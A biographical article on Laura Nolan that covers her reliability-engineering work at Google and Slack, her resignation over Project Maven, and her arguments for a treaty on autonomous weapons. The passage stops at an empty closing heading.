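# Laura Nolan: Google reliability engineer and campaigner against autonomous weapons

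## Her career in site reliability engineering

Laura Nolan is an Irish software engineer who works in site reliability engineering (SRE), which uses software engineering to keep large computer services running and to learn from their failures. She became known outside her profession in 2018, when she resigned from Google over Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Since then she has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a further human command. She has campaigned through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics and technologists, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

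Site reliability engineers write software, but they are mainly responsible for how software behaves once people depend on it. After a serious failure they usually write an incident report explaining how the service failed, how engineers restored it and what should change. The name site reliability engineering (SRE) comes from Google and dates from about 2003. In late 2023 Nolan told the technology podcast Screaming in the Cloud that, as far as she understood, Google had no definite start date for SRE and simply picked the day Ben Treynor, who founded the discipline there, joined. In Google's *Life of An SRE*, a podcast panel of former Google engineers, she described SRE as an informal kind of systems thinking, the study of how a system's structure and the interactions among its parts produce its behaviour. She counts the people who run the system among its parts.

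### Early jobs and Google

Nolan has a degree in computer science from Trinity College Dublin, where she became a Trinity Scholar, and a master's in advanced software engineering, according to *Laura Nolan*, ICRAC's profile of her. Before Google, she worked for Curam Software, an Irish company that is now part of IBM, and for the shopping site gilt.com. Gilt ran flash sales, which bring many buyers to a site at once, and her job was to keep the site fast and stable during them.

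Nolan joined Google in 2013 and, by her own account, stayed until 2018. The biography printed with *Distributed Consensus Algorithms for Extreme Reliability*, a conference talk she gave in Dublin in May 2015, also says she had been at the company for two years. She began on the data systems behind Google's advertising business, including Mesa, a very large data warehouse, and Photon, a data pipeline that ran in several datacentres at once so that the loss of one would not stop it. She moved on to alerting and then networking, according to *Laura Nolan*, a later USENIX speaker biography. Her networking work was on the edge of Google's network, while the company was merging its network teams into site reliability engineering. When she left, she was a staff site reliability engineer, a senior technical grade.

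### "Managing Critical State"

In 2016, Google published *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book that spread the discipline to the rest of the industry. Nolan wrote its chapter on distributed consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on something when the network between them is unreliable.

Google's chapter *Managing Critical State* opens with cases in which engineers tried to manage without distributed consensus. In one, two file servers hold copies of the same files. One leads and accepts changes, and the other follows. They send each other regular signals called heartbeats. If the heartbeats stop, the server that misses them sends its partner a command to shut down and takes over as leader. Nolan noted that this was standard practice in the industry and called it "conceptually unsound". A server can't distinguish a dead partner from a slow network. When the network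 starts to lose messages, both servers can miss heartbeats and send the shutdown command. If the commands are lost too, both servers act as leader and accept changes, which corrupts the files. Engineers call this a split brain. If the commands arrive, both servers shut down and nobody can reach the files.

A second case avoids the corruption by calling a human whenever the machines lose contact with each other. Nolan objected that this scales badly because a network fault big enough to cause the problem will probably already be keeping the on-call engineers busy. She added that a person is no better able than the machines to determine which side is still running.

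Her answer is to have the machines vote, using a protocol that mathematicians have proved correct. The best-known such protocol is Paxos. To make a decision, a machine sends the others a numbered proposal. Each of them agrees only if it has not already received a higher number, and writes its agreement to disk so that it survives a restart. Once a majority of the whole group has agreed, including unreachable machines in the count, the proposer can commit the decision. This prevents two leaders, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and the rules bar that member from agreeing to both.

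A service that runs as *n* copies, or replicas, needs a majority of them to elect a leader and accept changes. A majority is the smallest whole number greater than *n*/2, so a group of 2*f* + 1 replicas can lose *f* of them and keep working. With five replicas, a majority is three, so the service survives two crashes but stops after a third. If all five are healthy but a cut cable separates three from the other two, the three keep working. The other two cannot elect a rival leader, and any customer who can reach only those two gets no service until someone repairs the cable. According to the chapter, a system must give up either some availability or consistent data during a split, and for something like financial records, consistency must come first.

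Three replicas would cost less than five, and they survive one failure. But most downtime comes from planned maintenance, and with one of three replicas down for maintenance, a single unexpected crash halts the group. Five replicas can survive both. Adding a sixth does not help and can make things worse. The majority rises to four, so the group still survives only two failures, now 33% of its members, down from 40%. If the sixth replica shares a datacentre with one of the others, a power cut there takes down two replicas at once, the most the group can lose.

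Nolan called any alternative to consensus "a ticking bomb waiting to explode in your systems". She was also clear that no protocol can guarantee that a vote will finish on an unreliable network. The protocols do guarantee that the group never commits two conflicting decisions, and spare replicas make progress likely. The five-replica calculation also assumes that failed replicas simply stop responding. If they may return wrong answers, surviving two failures takes seven replicas. Replication doesn't protect against a software bug or an administrator's mistake either, since every copy can have the same bug and carry out the same mistaken command. The chapter has lasted well for a technical text. Google's page for the completely rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* still refers readers to the original chapter for distributed consensus.

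### Slack and two more books

After leaving Google in 2018, Nolan took a sabbatical, according to a USENIX conference biography from that year. By June 2019 she was at Slack, the workplace messaging company. Nolan and Schlossnagle's *Ethics in SRE* (2019), a conference talk, lists Slack as her affiliation. She stayed for what she later called "three and a bit years". QCon's *Laura Nolan*, a speaker biography from 2020, lists her as a senior staff engineer. At Slack she worked on the layer that receives users' connections and distributes them across the company's servers, and on the systems that let its internal services find and communicate with each other.

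She started by introducing a weekly production meeting in her new team, covering recent failures, problems facing the people on call and upcoming risky changes. She then introduced circuit breaking and throttling. With circuit breaking, a program that keeps getting errors or slow answers from another program stops calling it for a while. Without it, programs tend to retry, which adds load to a service that is already failing. Throttling sets a hard limit on how many requests one program may send another.

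She contributed to two more books. *Seeking SRE* grew out of a conversation at a conference in 2016 and has close to 40 authors, as its editor recounts in O'Reilly's *And So It Begins*. She probably wrote the chapter "Active Teaching and Learning", on training engineers through games and exercises instead of slides. The index in Safari Books Online lists a card game about managing incidents and a passage on production meetings under that chapter. She also wrote three pieces for Stolarsky and Woo's *97 Things Every SRE Should Know* (2020), a collection of very short essays. They cover planning work that is important but not urgent, risk and decay in systems made of people and machines, and the word "complex".

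The last of these explains much of how she interprets failures. Programmers, she wrote, call software complex when it is hard to understand and therefore hard to change without introducing errors. Engineers who run systems use the word as systems theory does, to describe a system with many interacting parts, some form of memory, and feedback loops. A small change in one part of such a system can have a large effect in another, and nobody can reliably predict how the whole will behave. By that definition, she argued, every computing system is complex, even one that runs on a single machine. When asked for simplicity, programmers therefore tidy the code, while systems engineers look for ways to limit the extremes of the system's behaviour.

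### The outage of January 4, 2021

Slack went down on January 4, 2021, the first working Monday of the year. The company published Nolan's report on the outage on February 1.

The trigger was an overloaded network device. Slack rents its computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and divides them among private networks connected by AWS devices called transit gateways. AWS runs the gateways and is supposed to add capacity as traffic grows. Slack's traffic falls to its lowest of the year over the holidays. On the first Monday back, everyone returns at once, and their Slack programs download more than usual because they have nothing recent stored. AWS did not add capacity fast enough, and one gateway began to drop data.

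According to Nolan's report for Slack, the engineers lost their dashboards almost immediately, because the dashboards ran in one private network and the database behind them in another, with the overloaded gateway in between. At 6:57 a.m. Slack was still delivering 99% of messages, but it usually delivers more than 99.999%, so messages were failing at roughly a thousand times the normal rate or more. At 7:00 there was a small surge in traffic, as there is every hour when reminders and automated messages go out. The servers that handle users' requests were already waiting on slow answers from other machines. The surge used up their remaining capacity, and Slack became unavailable.

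Slack's automatic scaling then made the problem worse. It adjusted the number of these servers according to how hard their processors were working and how many of their worker threads (the slots in which a server handles requests) were busy. A server that is waiting for an answer does little computing, so processor use had fallen, and the system began to shut servers down. Several engineers who were logged in to those servers to investigate lost their connections. But the waiting also kept the threads busy, and as the network got worse, this led the system to try to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15.

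Most of the new servers never came into service. A separate program, provision-service, had to set up each one, and it was working over the same bad network. The many simultaneous requests pushed it past a Linux limit on open files and an AWS quota. The half-built servers still counted towards Slack's own limit on servers, so they blocked the creation of working ones. The engineers could not build new dashboard servers either, because that also needed provision-service.

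They had provision-service running again by about 8:15, and an hour later Slack had enough servers to work again, though slowly. Slack's load balancers helped because they have a safety feature that sends traffic to all servers when most fail their health checks, in case the checks themselves are at fault. Meanwhile, AWS engineers had noticed the dropped data through their own monitoring and enlarged the gateways by hand, and by 10:40 the network was back to normal.

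In Nolan's account, each mechanism worked as its designers intended, and the damage came from the connections between them, particularly because so many relied on the same network and nobody had planned for its failure. Her remedies were therefore to put the dashboards in the same network as their database, test provision-service regularly under heavy load, review the rules for health checks and scaling, and ask AWS to enlarge the gateways before the end of the next holiday. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage* (2021), a commentary on her report, traces the causes one step further back. Slack had once kept everything in a single AWS account and repeatedly hit AWS's limits on requests. Splitting the system up solved that problem, but the parts then had to be joined by gateways, which introduced another limit.

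She also wrote Slack's report on the outage of May 12, 2020, which was similar but took all day to develop. Slack's load balancers kept a fixed number of slots for servers. A small in-house program looked for an empty slot for each new server before it cleared out the servers that had gone. This order did no harm until a database problem that morning pushed the number of servers above the number of slots. From then on, the program found no empty slot and quit every time it ran, so the load balancers' list of servers went out of date. In the late afternoon Slack began its routine reduction of servers, starting with the oldest, which were the only ones on the list. Users could not connect from 4:45 to 5:33 p.m., according to Slack's public notice, *Tuesday May 12, 2020* (2020). Slack had an alert for this situation, but it was broken and nobody had noticed, partly because the system had gone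 so long without needing attention.

### Automation and its operators

Nolan has since built a general argument on these cases. In The VOID's *Laura Nolan and Control Pain*, an interview for a project that collects incident reports, she said that the largest outages often start or grow because of the automation that companies use to run their own systems. She cited *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, for the point that automating a job makes the remaining work harder, because the operator now has to understand both the system and the automation. At Slack, the scaling rule could not take the network failure into account, so it started switching off servers, which no person who knew about the failure would have done.

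She therefore wants such tools to show what they are about to do and why, and to have an off switch that a person under pressure can find. She thinks people will always have more context than the software and should be able to overrule it. She admitted that building tools this way is expensive, and that a company with a hundred engineers cannot realistically do it itself.

Many SRE teams guide their work with service level objectives, numerical targets such as the share of requests that must succeed. Nolan also makes a more contentious claim, that these targets are useful for everyday faults but little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe, because the two have different causes and reducing the first does not reduce the second. On Screaming in the Cloud, she drew a comparison with BP, which was good at preventing trips and falls before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Her evidence is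 a handful of outages at Slack, Google, Reddit and Meta, which she picked because automation played a part in them. They show convincingly that automation can turn a fault into a disaster. Finding out how often it does so, compared with other causes, would require a count of large outages in general, which she did not offer.

These interests led her to study for a master's degree in human factors and system safety at Lund University in Sweden. She was working on it in late 2023 and completing it when USENIX introduced her at a conference in 2024. There she was struck by research from the 1980s and 1990s that the software industry had largely missed. It examined how people in cockpits and nuclear control rooms keep an accurate picture of what their automation is doing. From it she drew a distinction between prostheses, which do the work for their users and hide the details, and amplifiers,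 which let users do more and still see inside. She said software companies mostly build prostheses.

By then she had left Slack. USENIX listed her in 2022 as a principal engineer at Stanza Systems, a very small start-up building tools to manage load, for instance by letting a company serve its most important requests first when it cannot serve them all. She still held that post in early 2024, but by June 2026 she had moved to Reddit, the discussion site, according to USENIX's board page. Courtney Wang, an SRE at Reddit, had already told The VOID that Nolan's report on the January 2021 outage inspired him to write fuller, more narrative reports of his own.

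### USENIX

USENIX, a membership association for computing researchers and practitioners, runs SREcon, the main conference series in Nolan's field. She became involved in about 2015, by accident, she says, and co-chaired the European conference in 2017 and 2018. She later joined the steering committee for the whole series. She has sat on the USENIX board of directors since 2020.

USENIX members have backed her strongly, although few of them vote. In the 2024 election she received votes on 165 of 262 ballots, and the next-highest director received 129 (USENIX, 2024). In 2026 she received 134 from 187 ballots, about 72%, and again led all directors (USENIX, 2026). The number of eligible voters fell from 1,000 to 784 between the two elections. Her new term began on July 1, 2026.

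That decline is part of the background to her 2026 candidate's statement, which USENIX published. Nolan wrote that conferences face financial pressure, changing expectations and an uncertain industry, and that the difficulties of professional societies "are not behind us". She wanted to protect content chosen by practitioners and researchers, independence from companies with something to sell, and free access to published research. She had explained on Screaming in the Cloud that sponsoring SREcon does not buy a place on the programme. In the statement, she also listed her practical work of the previous two years, which included supporting the volunteers who chair each SREcon and starting a discussion track. In the biography below the statement, she put an MA in ethics ahead of her computing qualifications.

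## Project Maven and her resignation from Google

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. The Department of Defense had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work first asked for software to detect and classify objects in the video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against Islamic State. He also told the team to work out what computing power this would take and how to provide it.

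Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said the software would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped it would let one analyst do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He said people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", but that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon".

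### What Google supplied

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team, who valued Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. She later wrote to them that the figure was wrong, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

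According to Fortune (2018), a Google spokesperson said in March 2018 that the Pentagon was using TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, and only on unclassified data. An internal timeline that The Intercept obtained describes a closer partnership, in which Google's engineers were continually improving the product with the military, including its user interface. The product's core was software to detect, classify and, to a limited extent, track certain kinds of object. In October 2017 a Google team visited an air force base to meet the analysts who were due to start testing the product in June 2018.

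The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon barred the release of all 5,000 pages it holds on Google's part in Maven, because it said they contain security information about critical infrastructure. Outsiders therefore can't check exactly what Google's software did, or much of what Nolan has since said about it.

### What Google asked her to do

Nolan gave her fullest account to Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022). In late 2017 she was the technical lead of a team that ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure. On a visit to San Francisco, she learned from a colleague that her team would have to be involved in a very big upcoming project. Google planned to build air-gapped data centres, whose computers are physically separated from other networks, so that it could process classified information. She asked why the company wanted something so complex and expensive, and he told her about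 Project Maven.

She described the assignment slightly differently in *Laura*, a profile for Stop Killer Robots, the campaign she later joined. She said Google asked her to help obtain a higher security certification for its cloud platform, so that it could run Maven on its own machines instead of the Pentagon's. The Sunday Business Post's *Google's Dublin workers asked to work on US drone warfare project* describes the job as helping to develop a system that would keep US defence data classified on Google's systems. All three accounts probably describe the same project. Bloomberg explained that Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates needed to hold sensitive or classified government data, that Google did not, and that an air gap was a critical part of the service customers with such data wanted.

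The Guardian published a different version in 2019. Slashdot's *Ex-Google Engineer Says That Robot Weapons May Cause Accidental Mass Killings* repeats the newspaper's statement that Google recruited her to Maven in 2017. My TechDecisions, also following the Guardian, reported that Google asked Nolan and others to build a system to help AI distinguish people from objects faster. That would mean she helped develop the recognition software, but the same article quotes her as saying she was "not directly involved in speeding up the video footage recognition".

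The infrastructure version is much better supported. Nolan has told it consistently, and it fits her work as a reliability engineer, whereas computer vision is a different specialism. In June 2018, months before Nolan told her story to The New York Times, Bloomberg reported that engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an air gap that would help the company win military contracts. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", but Bloomberg's sources declined to name them. Google's emails also connect Maven with certification. In September 2017 Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud certification, which she called "priceless". The Guardian probably confused what Maven did with what Nolan did.

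The sources also disagree about when she found out. The Irish Times' *Rise of the killer robots* puts it in early 2018. Late 2017 is more likely, because Nolan gives 2017 in both of her accounts. She also worked on cloud infrastructure, and Bloomberg reported that most staff outside the cloud unit knew nothing about Maven until February 2018. But the date is uncertain, because she gave her accounts years later and the introduction to the Mozilla interview wrongly credits her with nine years at Google. If she did find out in late 2017, she stayed for about six months afterwards.

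### Her argument about the "kill chain"

Nolan says she knew at once that she could not work on Maven, "no matter how indirectly". She reasons that Maven's output is used in selecting targets and depends on infrastructure, so whoever runs that infrastructure is part of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Google disputed the claim about targets. It told staff that the partnership was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes", and told the press that the technology flagged images for human review and was intended to save lives, according to The Week's *Project Maven*. The intention may have been sincere, since an analyst who misses less may notice more civilians. But human review doesn't remove Maven from the kill chain, because the person who reviews a flagged image may go on to propose a target. Cukor had said publicly that the aim was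 to help weapon systems detect objects, and Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* reported that the programme's uses had already begun to include drone strikes and missile attacks. Nolan's argument is stronger on this point, although nobody has shown publicly that Google's own software contributed to a strike.

Her claim about infrastructure is true only in a weak sense, because Maven did not need Google's air-gapped data centres. The Pentagon had its own machines, and Maven's team was using an algorithm in the Middle East in December 2017, when the data centres were still a plan. Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not very difficult technically and that Google could easily find other engineers to build it. Nolan's argument therefore holds only if it is about taking part, whether or not her work made a difference. That seems to be what she meant, since she told Mozilla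 that no individual can stop a large corporation, but that she could walk away "and not contribute to it".

The conclusion is harder to defend, because it has no obvious stopping point. *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (Bend Bulletin, 2018), a reprint of an October 2018 New York Times article, gives the example of Colossus, a storage system that Google uses for Search, Maps and Gmail. If Maven had also stored files there, the engineers who repaired Colossus and the people who kept the data centre supplied with electricity would have helped to make Maven's output possible. By Nolan's reasoning, they would all have been part of the kill chain.

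Nolan more or less accepted this. She told The New York Times that most Google engineers would find it very hard to be sure their work did not contribute to such projects. Her "personal feeling" was that if the organisation was doing something she found ethically unacceptable, she was contributing to it. This view is consistent, but it puts almost everyone at Google in the kill chain, so the phrase does little to distinguish degrees of responsibility.

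Her own refusal does not depend on so broad a principle. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed factors for judging the likely uses of a technology, including its primary purpose, how unique it is, and whether Google is providing a general-purpose tool or developing a custom one. Nolan's case differs from the storage engineer's in similar ways. The storage engineer maintains a general tool, used mainly for things like email and maps, and may never learn that Maven relies on it. Nolan knew what the data centres were for before she did any work on them, and her colleague gave Maven as the reason for building them. The distinction isn't perfect, since financial firms also buy air-gapped systems, and Google also wanted the certification to compete for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion. Still, it gave her a good reason to refuse without implying that every storage engineer should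 resign.

### The protest of 2018 and her departure

Nolan took her objections to "pretty much every senior person" she could. Others were objecting too. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website, and the news reached the press in March. One source told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the Group of Nine's objections and said the air gap would be postponed. Another source said only that the group had reduced its scope.

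Employees also wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking the company to leave Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Trajectory Magazine later put the number at almost 4,000, and Bloomberg at over 4,000, roughly 5% of full-time staff. Nolan signed the letter, according to ICRAC. About a dozen employees resigned in May.

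On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019 (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*). Google published its AI Principles on June 7. Nolan left that month, when the protesters appeared to have won.

She explained this by pointing to the principles, in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Nolan thought the promise about weapons missed most of the problem. She called the weapon "the tip of the spear" and said that a great deal of surveillance and analysis lay behind each use of one, which was the part that interested Google. She thought the promise about surveillance was almost meaningless, because there were no treaties or commonly accepted rules on surveillance. In her view, the "norms" were whatever the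 Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) wanted to do, so a US government project such as Maven would easily meet them. She took the clause as a sign that Google was "very much willing" to do more work of this kind, and called it the last straw. She also expected to be able to speak more freely outside the company.

Nolan told Mozilla that Maven would follow every individual in an area in near real time, and that there was talk of an interface in which a user could click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions. The project timeline that The Intercept obtained confirms that Google worked on a user interface, but it mentions only limited tracking of certain classes of objects. She may have been describing plans for later versions.

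The text of the principles mostly supports her reading. The weapons clause applied to technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and Google could argue that software for labelling video fell outside it. Google also said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, and it was still pursuing defence cloud contracts that month. Kelleher (2018) reported the principles the day they came out, under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. But Nolan's explanation leaves out another clause, which ruled out technology whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A strict reading of that clause might have excluded the tracking of whole neighbourhoods, but Google's own reviewers decided how strictly to read it.

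According to The Irish Times, Nolan had already decided to take a job elsewhere by the time Google gave up the contract. The principles could still have been a "last straw", but the timing suggests that they confirmed a decision she was already close to making.

Google kept some connection with Maven. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, according to The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email. Google had stopped supplying image recognition but would still rent out computers. By Nolan's reasoning, the engineers who ran those computers remained in the kill chain. Their position was closer to the storage engineer's than to Nolan's because the service was an ordinary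 product that any customer could buy, but after Walker's email they could no longer say they did not know Maven would use it.

Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, said the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018 (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Nolan was right not to rely on the pledge, but its removal also counts a little against her reading of it, because Google would have had little reason to delete the surveillance clause if it had permitted nearly everything. By May 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini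 models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", over the objections of hundreds of employees, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

### Maven in the Iran war

Maven grew after Google left. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, built by the data analytics company Palantir. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it can suggest targets and help personnel rank them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a talk in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer explained that the system also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes munitions and a line of attack.

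The US used Maven heavily in the war that it and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Maven helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the number reached 13,000 within a month. Hudson (2026) noted in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon made the system a "program of record" in March, which gives it long-term status.

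A system used in this way is clearly part of the kill chain. In 2018, Nolan's phrase was partly a prediction about where a tool for labelling video would lead, and it was right. But Palantir's system does far more than the software Google worked on, and Google's contract had ended seven years before the war, so Maven's use in Iran can't show that Google's work led to anyone's death. Maven is also not an autonomous weapon, because people still decide whether to strike.

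Early in the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, killing mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the attack was a US airstrike and a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The first reports mainly blamed people. According to a New York Times report that Gizmodo summarised, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed this to the command running the war, and anonymous officials thought AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance for missing new walls and a separate entrance that were visible in satellite images. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake. The Los Angeles Times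 later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not communicate with each other, according to The Decoder. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compared the strike with two earlier US attacks in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified civilians in 2021.

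Maven came under suspicion again in September, when Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven. A French summary of Bloomberg's report is titled *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

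These reports can all be true. Maven may have recommended the site because the Defense Intelligence Agency's old entry was in its data, and a person may then have approved the strike without checking. In that case the software worked as intended and still passed on the mistake, much as Slack's automation did in the outages Nolan later wrote about. But the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and the public evidence does not establish whether this happened. It also does not show what Maven displayed to the people reviewing the target, how long they had to look at it, or whether anyone asked for the further image analysis that might have revealed a school.

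## Her campaign and arguments against autonomous weapons

Nolan became a campaigner after speaking to The New York Times about Project Maven in 2018. The interview led Stop Killer Robots to invite her to the United Nations to explain what was wrong with AI weapons, she told the Internet Health Report. By September 2019 she had briefed diplomats in New York and Geneva, according to a Guardian interview republished by the Lebanese Ministry of Information (*Ex-Google worker fears ‘killer robots’ could cause mass atrocities*). In 2021 she represented technology workers' views at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Liz O'Sullivan, a fellow member of ICRAC, told the journalist Julia Angwin (2021).

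Her talks include *Why we must ban autonomous weapons* (2020), given to British Pugwash, a scientists' arms-control group, and *Killer Robots Considered Harmful* (2022), given at a programming conference. ICRAC lists her among its leadership as IT secretary. Its website carries other members' work under her name, including a statement Matthew Breay Bolton delivered at the UN in May 2025.

The main talks between states on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They began in 2014.

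### What she wants to ban

In 2019 Nolan called for a treaty against all AI weapons that no person operates, like the one that bans chemical weapons. By 2022 she was describing a proposal to ban autonomous weapons and set rules to make sure that other weapons with some autonomy are safe.

The test in both cases is meaningful human control, meaning a person must understand and be actively involved in each decision to use force. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), given to a committee of the Irish parliament, offers some practical criteria. Users should be able to understand how the system works, predict what it will do, and limit where and for how long it operates. Human Rights Watch would ban systems that inherently lack such control, along with all autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest.

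The ban Nolan seeks would exclude remotely piloted drones, because a crew controls them. It would also exclude missile defences, which she told the Guardian are "under full human control". That is an overstatement, since some can select and fire at an incoming missile by themselves. O'Sullivan gave a better reason for exempting missile defences, which is that they are stationary, do not target individuals, and always have somebody watching them.

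A drone that uses face recognition to hunt people is the clearest case for a ban. Nolan said such a weapon was already technically possible, and cited a small Turkish drone with built-in face recognition. She thought face recognition was not accurate enough for this use, but a rule against targeting people would prohibit the drone even if its accuracy improved.

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, is harder to classify. It circles over an area until it detects an unrecognised radar signal, then attacks the source. The Irish Times gave it as an example in its 2020 interview article on Nolan, but she did not discuss it there. It fits her definition of an autonomous weapon because it attacks without a specific human command. However, it targets equipment, and a commander could restrict it to a small area for a short time, so a treaty of the kind Human Rights Watch describes might regulate rather than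 ban it.

### Software that nobody can fully test

Nolan's main technical argument concerns the number of states a program can be in. In the 2019 article *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, she explained that every additional variable multiplies that number. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no variables has 2⁶⁰ possible states, more than a billion billion. Checking all of them at a million per second would take about 36,500 years. Engineers usually test software from a freshly started, predictable state, so they learn less about how it will behave after hours in the field.

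The same is true of airliner software, which engineers have made very safe without testing every state. Nolan accepted that methods exist for building safety-critical software, but she claimed that research on safety-critical *autonomous* systems was in its infancy and that the problem might be unsolvable.

Nolan often compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars. In early 2020 she told The Irish Times that rich companies had worked on the cars for ten years or more, and nobody knew if they would ever be safe enough for the roads. Yet a car's task, to get from A to B without a collision, is much simpler than a weapon's. Her doubt about cars is now out of date. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. But Waymo developed the service by driving millions of miles on public roads, at first with a person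 ready to take the wheel. An army can't prepare a weapon that way because, in Nolan's words, "you don't have a war scenario on demand".

She also said in the Guardian interview that only a real combat zone could properly test these weapons. Armies can in fact find many faults through simulations and exercises, but they can't fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to outwit the weapon. Nolan noted that people can fool both computer vision and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and that AI tends to do badly in surroundings unlike those it was trained in.

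An enemy might also hack the weapon. Nolan wrote that this is worse for autonomous weapons because nobody is directly controlling them, so people may not notice at once that their behaviour has changed. But a piloted drone depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam or take over, and she acknowledged that people have already hacked such drones. A weapon that needs no link avoids this weakness, which is one reason armies want autonomy, but it may be impossible to call back. Nolan identifies a real danger, but she does not show that autonomous weapons are easier to hijack than piloted ones.

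### Hunters and insurgents

In one of Nolan's examples, an autonomous weapon comes across a group of armed men who look like insurgents but are out hunting for food. She asked how the machine would distinguish an 18-year-old fighter from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits. Its camera would show a young man with a gun in both cases. The difference is what he intends to do, which a person would have to work out from context, such as local habits or the time of year.

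A very accurate machine could still kill many hunters if hunters are much more common than insurgents. Suppose it meets 100 groups of insurgents and 1,900 groups of hunters, and classifies 95% of each correctly. It attacks 95 groups of insurgents and the 5% of hunter groups it misclassifies, which is also 95, so half of its attacks are on hunters.

A drone pilot watching the same video could make the same mistake, and a frightened soldier might be more likely to. In *Laws on LAWS*, a survey of the debate published by the US Air Force's Air University, Noor reports that supporters expect machines to act conservatively because they are free of the psychological pressure that leads people to make emotional decisions. Programmers could make the weapon attack only when it was almost certain, but if its sensors can't tell fighters from civilians, it would then attack almost nobody. A 1977 protocol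 to the Geneva Conventions also requires this caution, since it counts anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The example is therefore a strong argument against sending autonomous weapons after fighters who live among civilians, but a weak one against using them on tanks, which are unlikely to be mistaken for civilian hunters.

Another rule of war, proportionality, forbids attacks even on the right target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nolan said nobody has been able to write strict rules for this, because it takes "quite subtle human judgment". A commander could make that judgment in advance and send the weapon only to a place with few civilians, for a short time, which is reasonable when the limits are tight. But Nolan pointed out that armies want autonomy so that weapons can pursue moving targets beyond communications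 range. By the time such a weapon attacks, a bus may have arrived that the commander's judgment didn't account for.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

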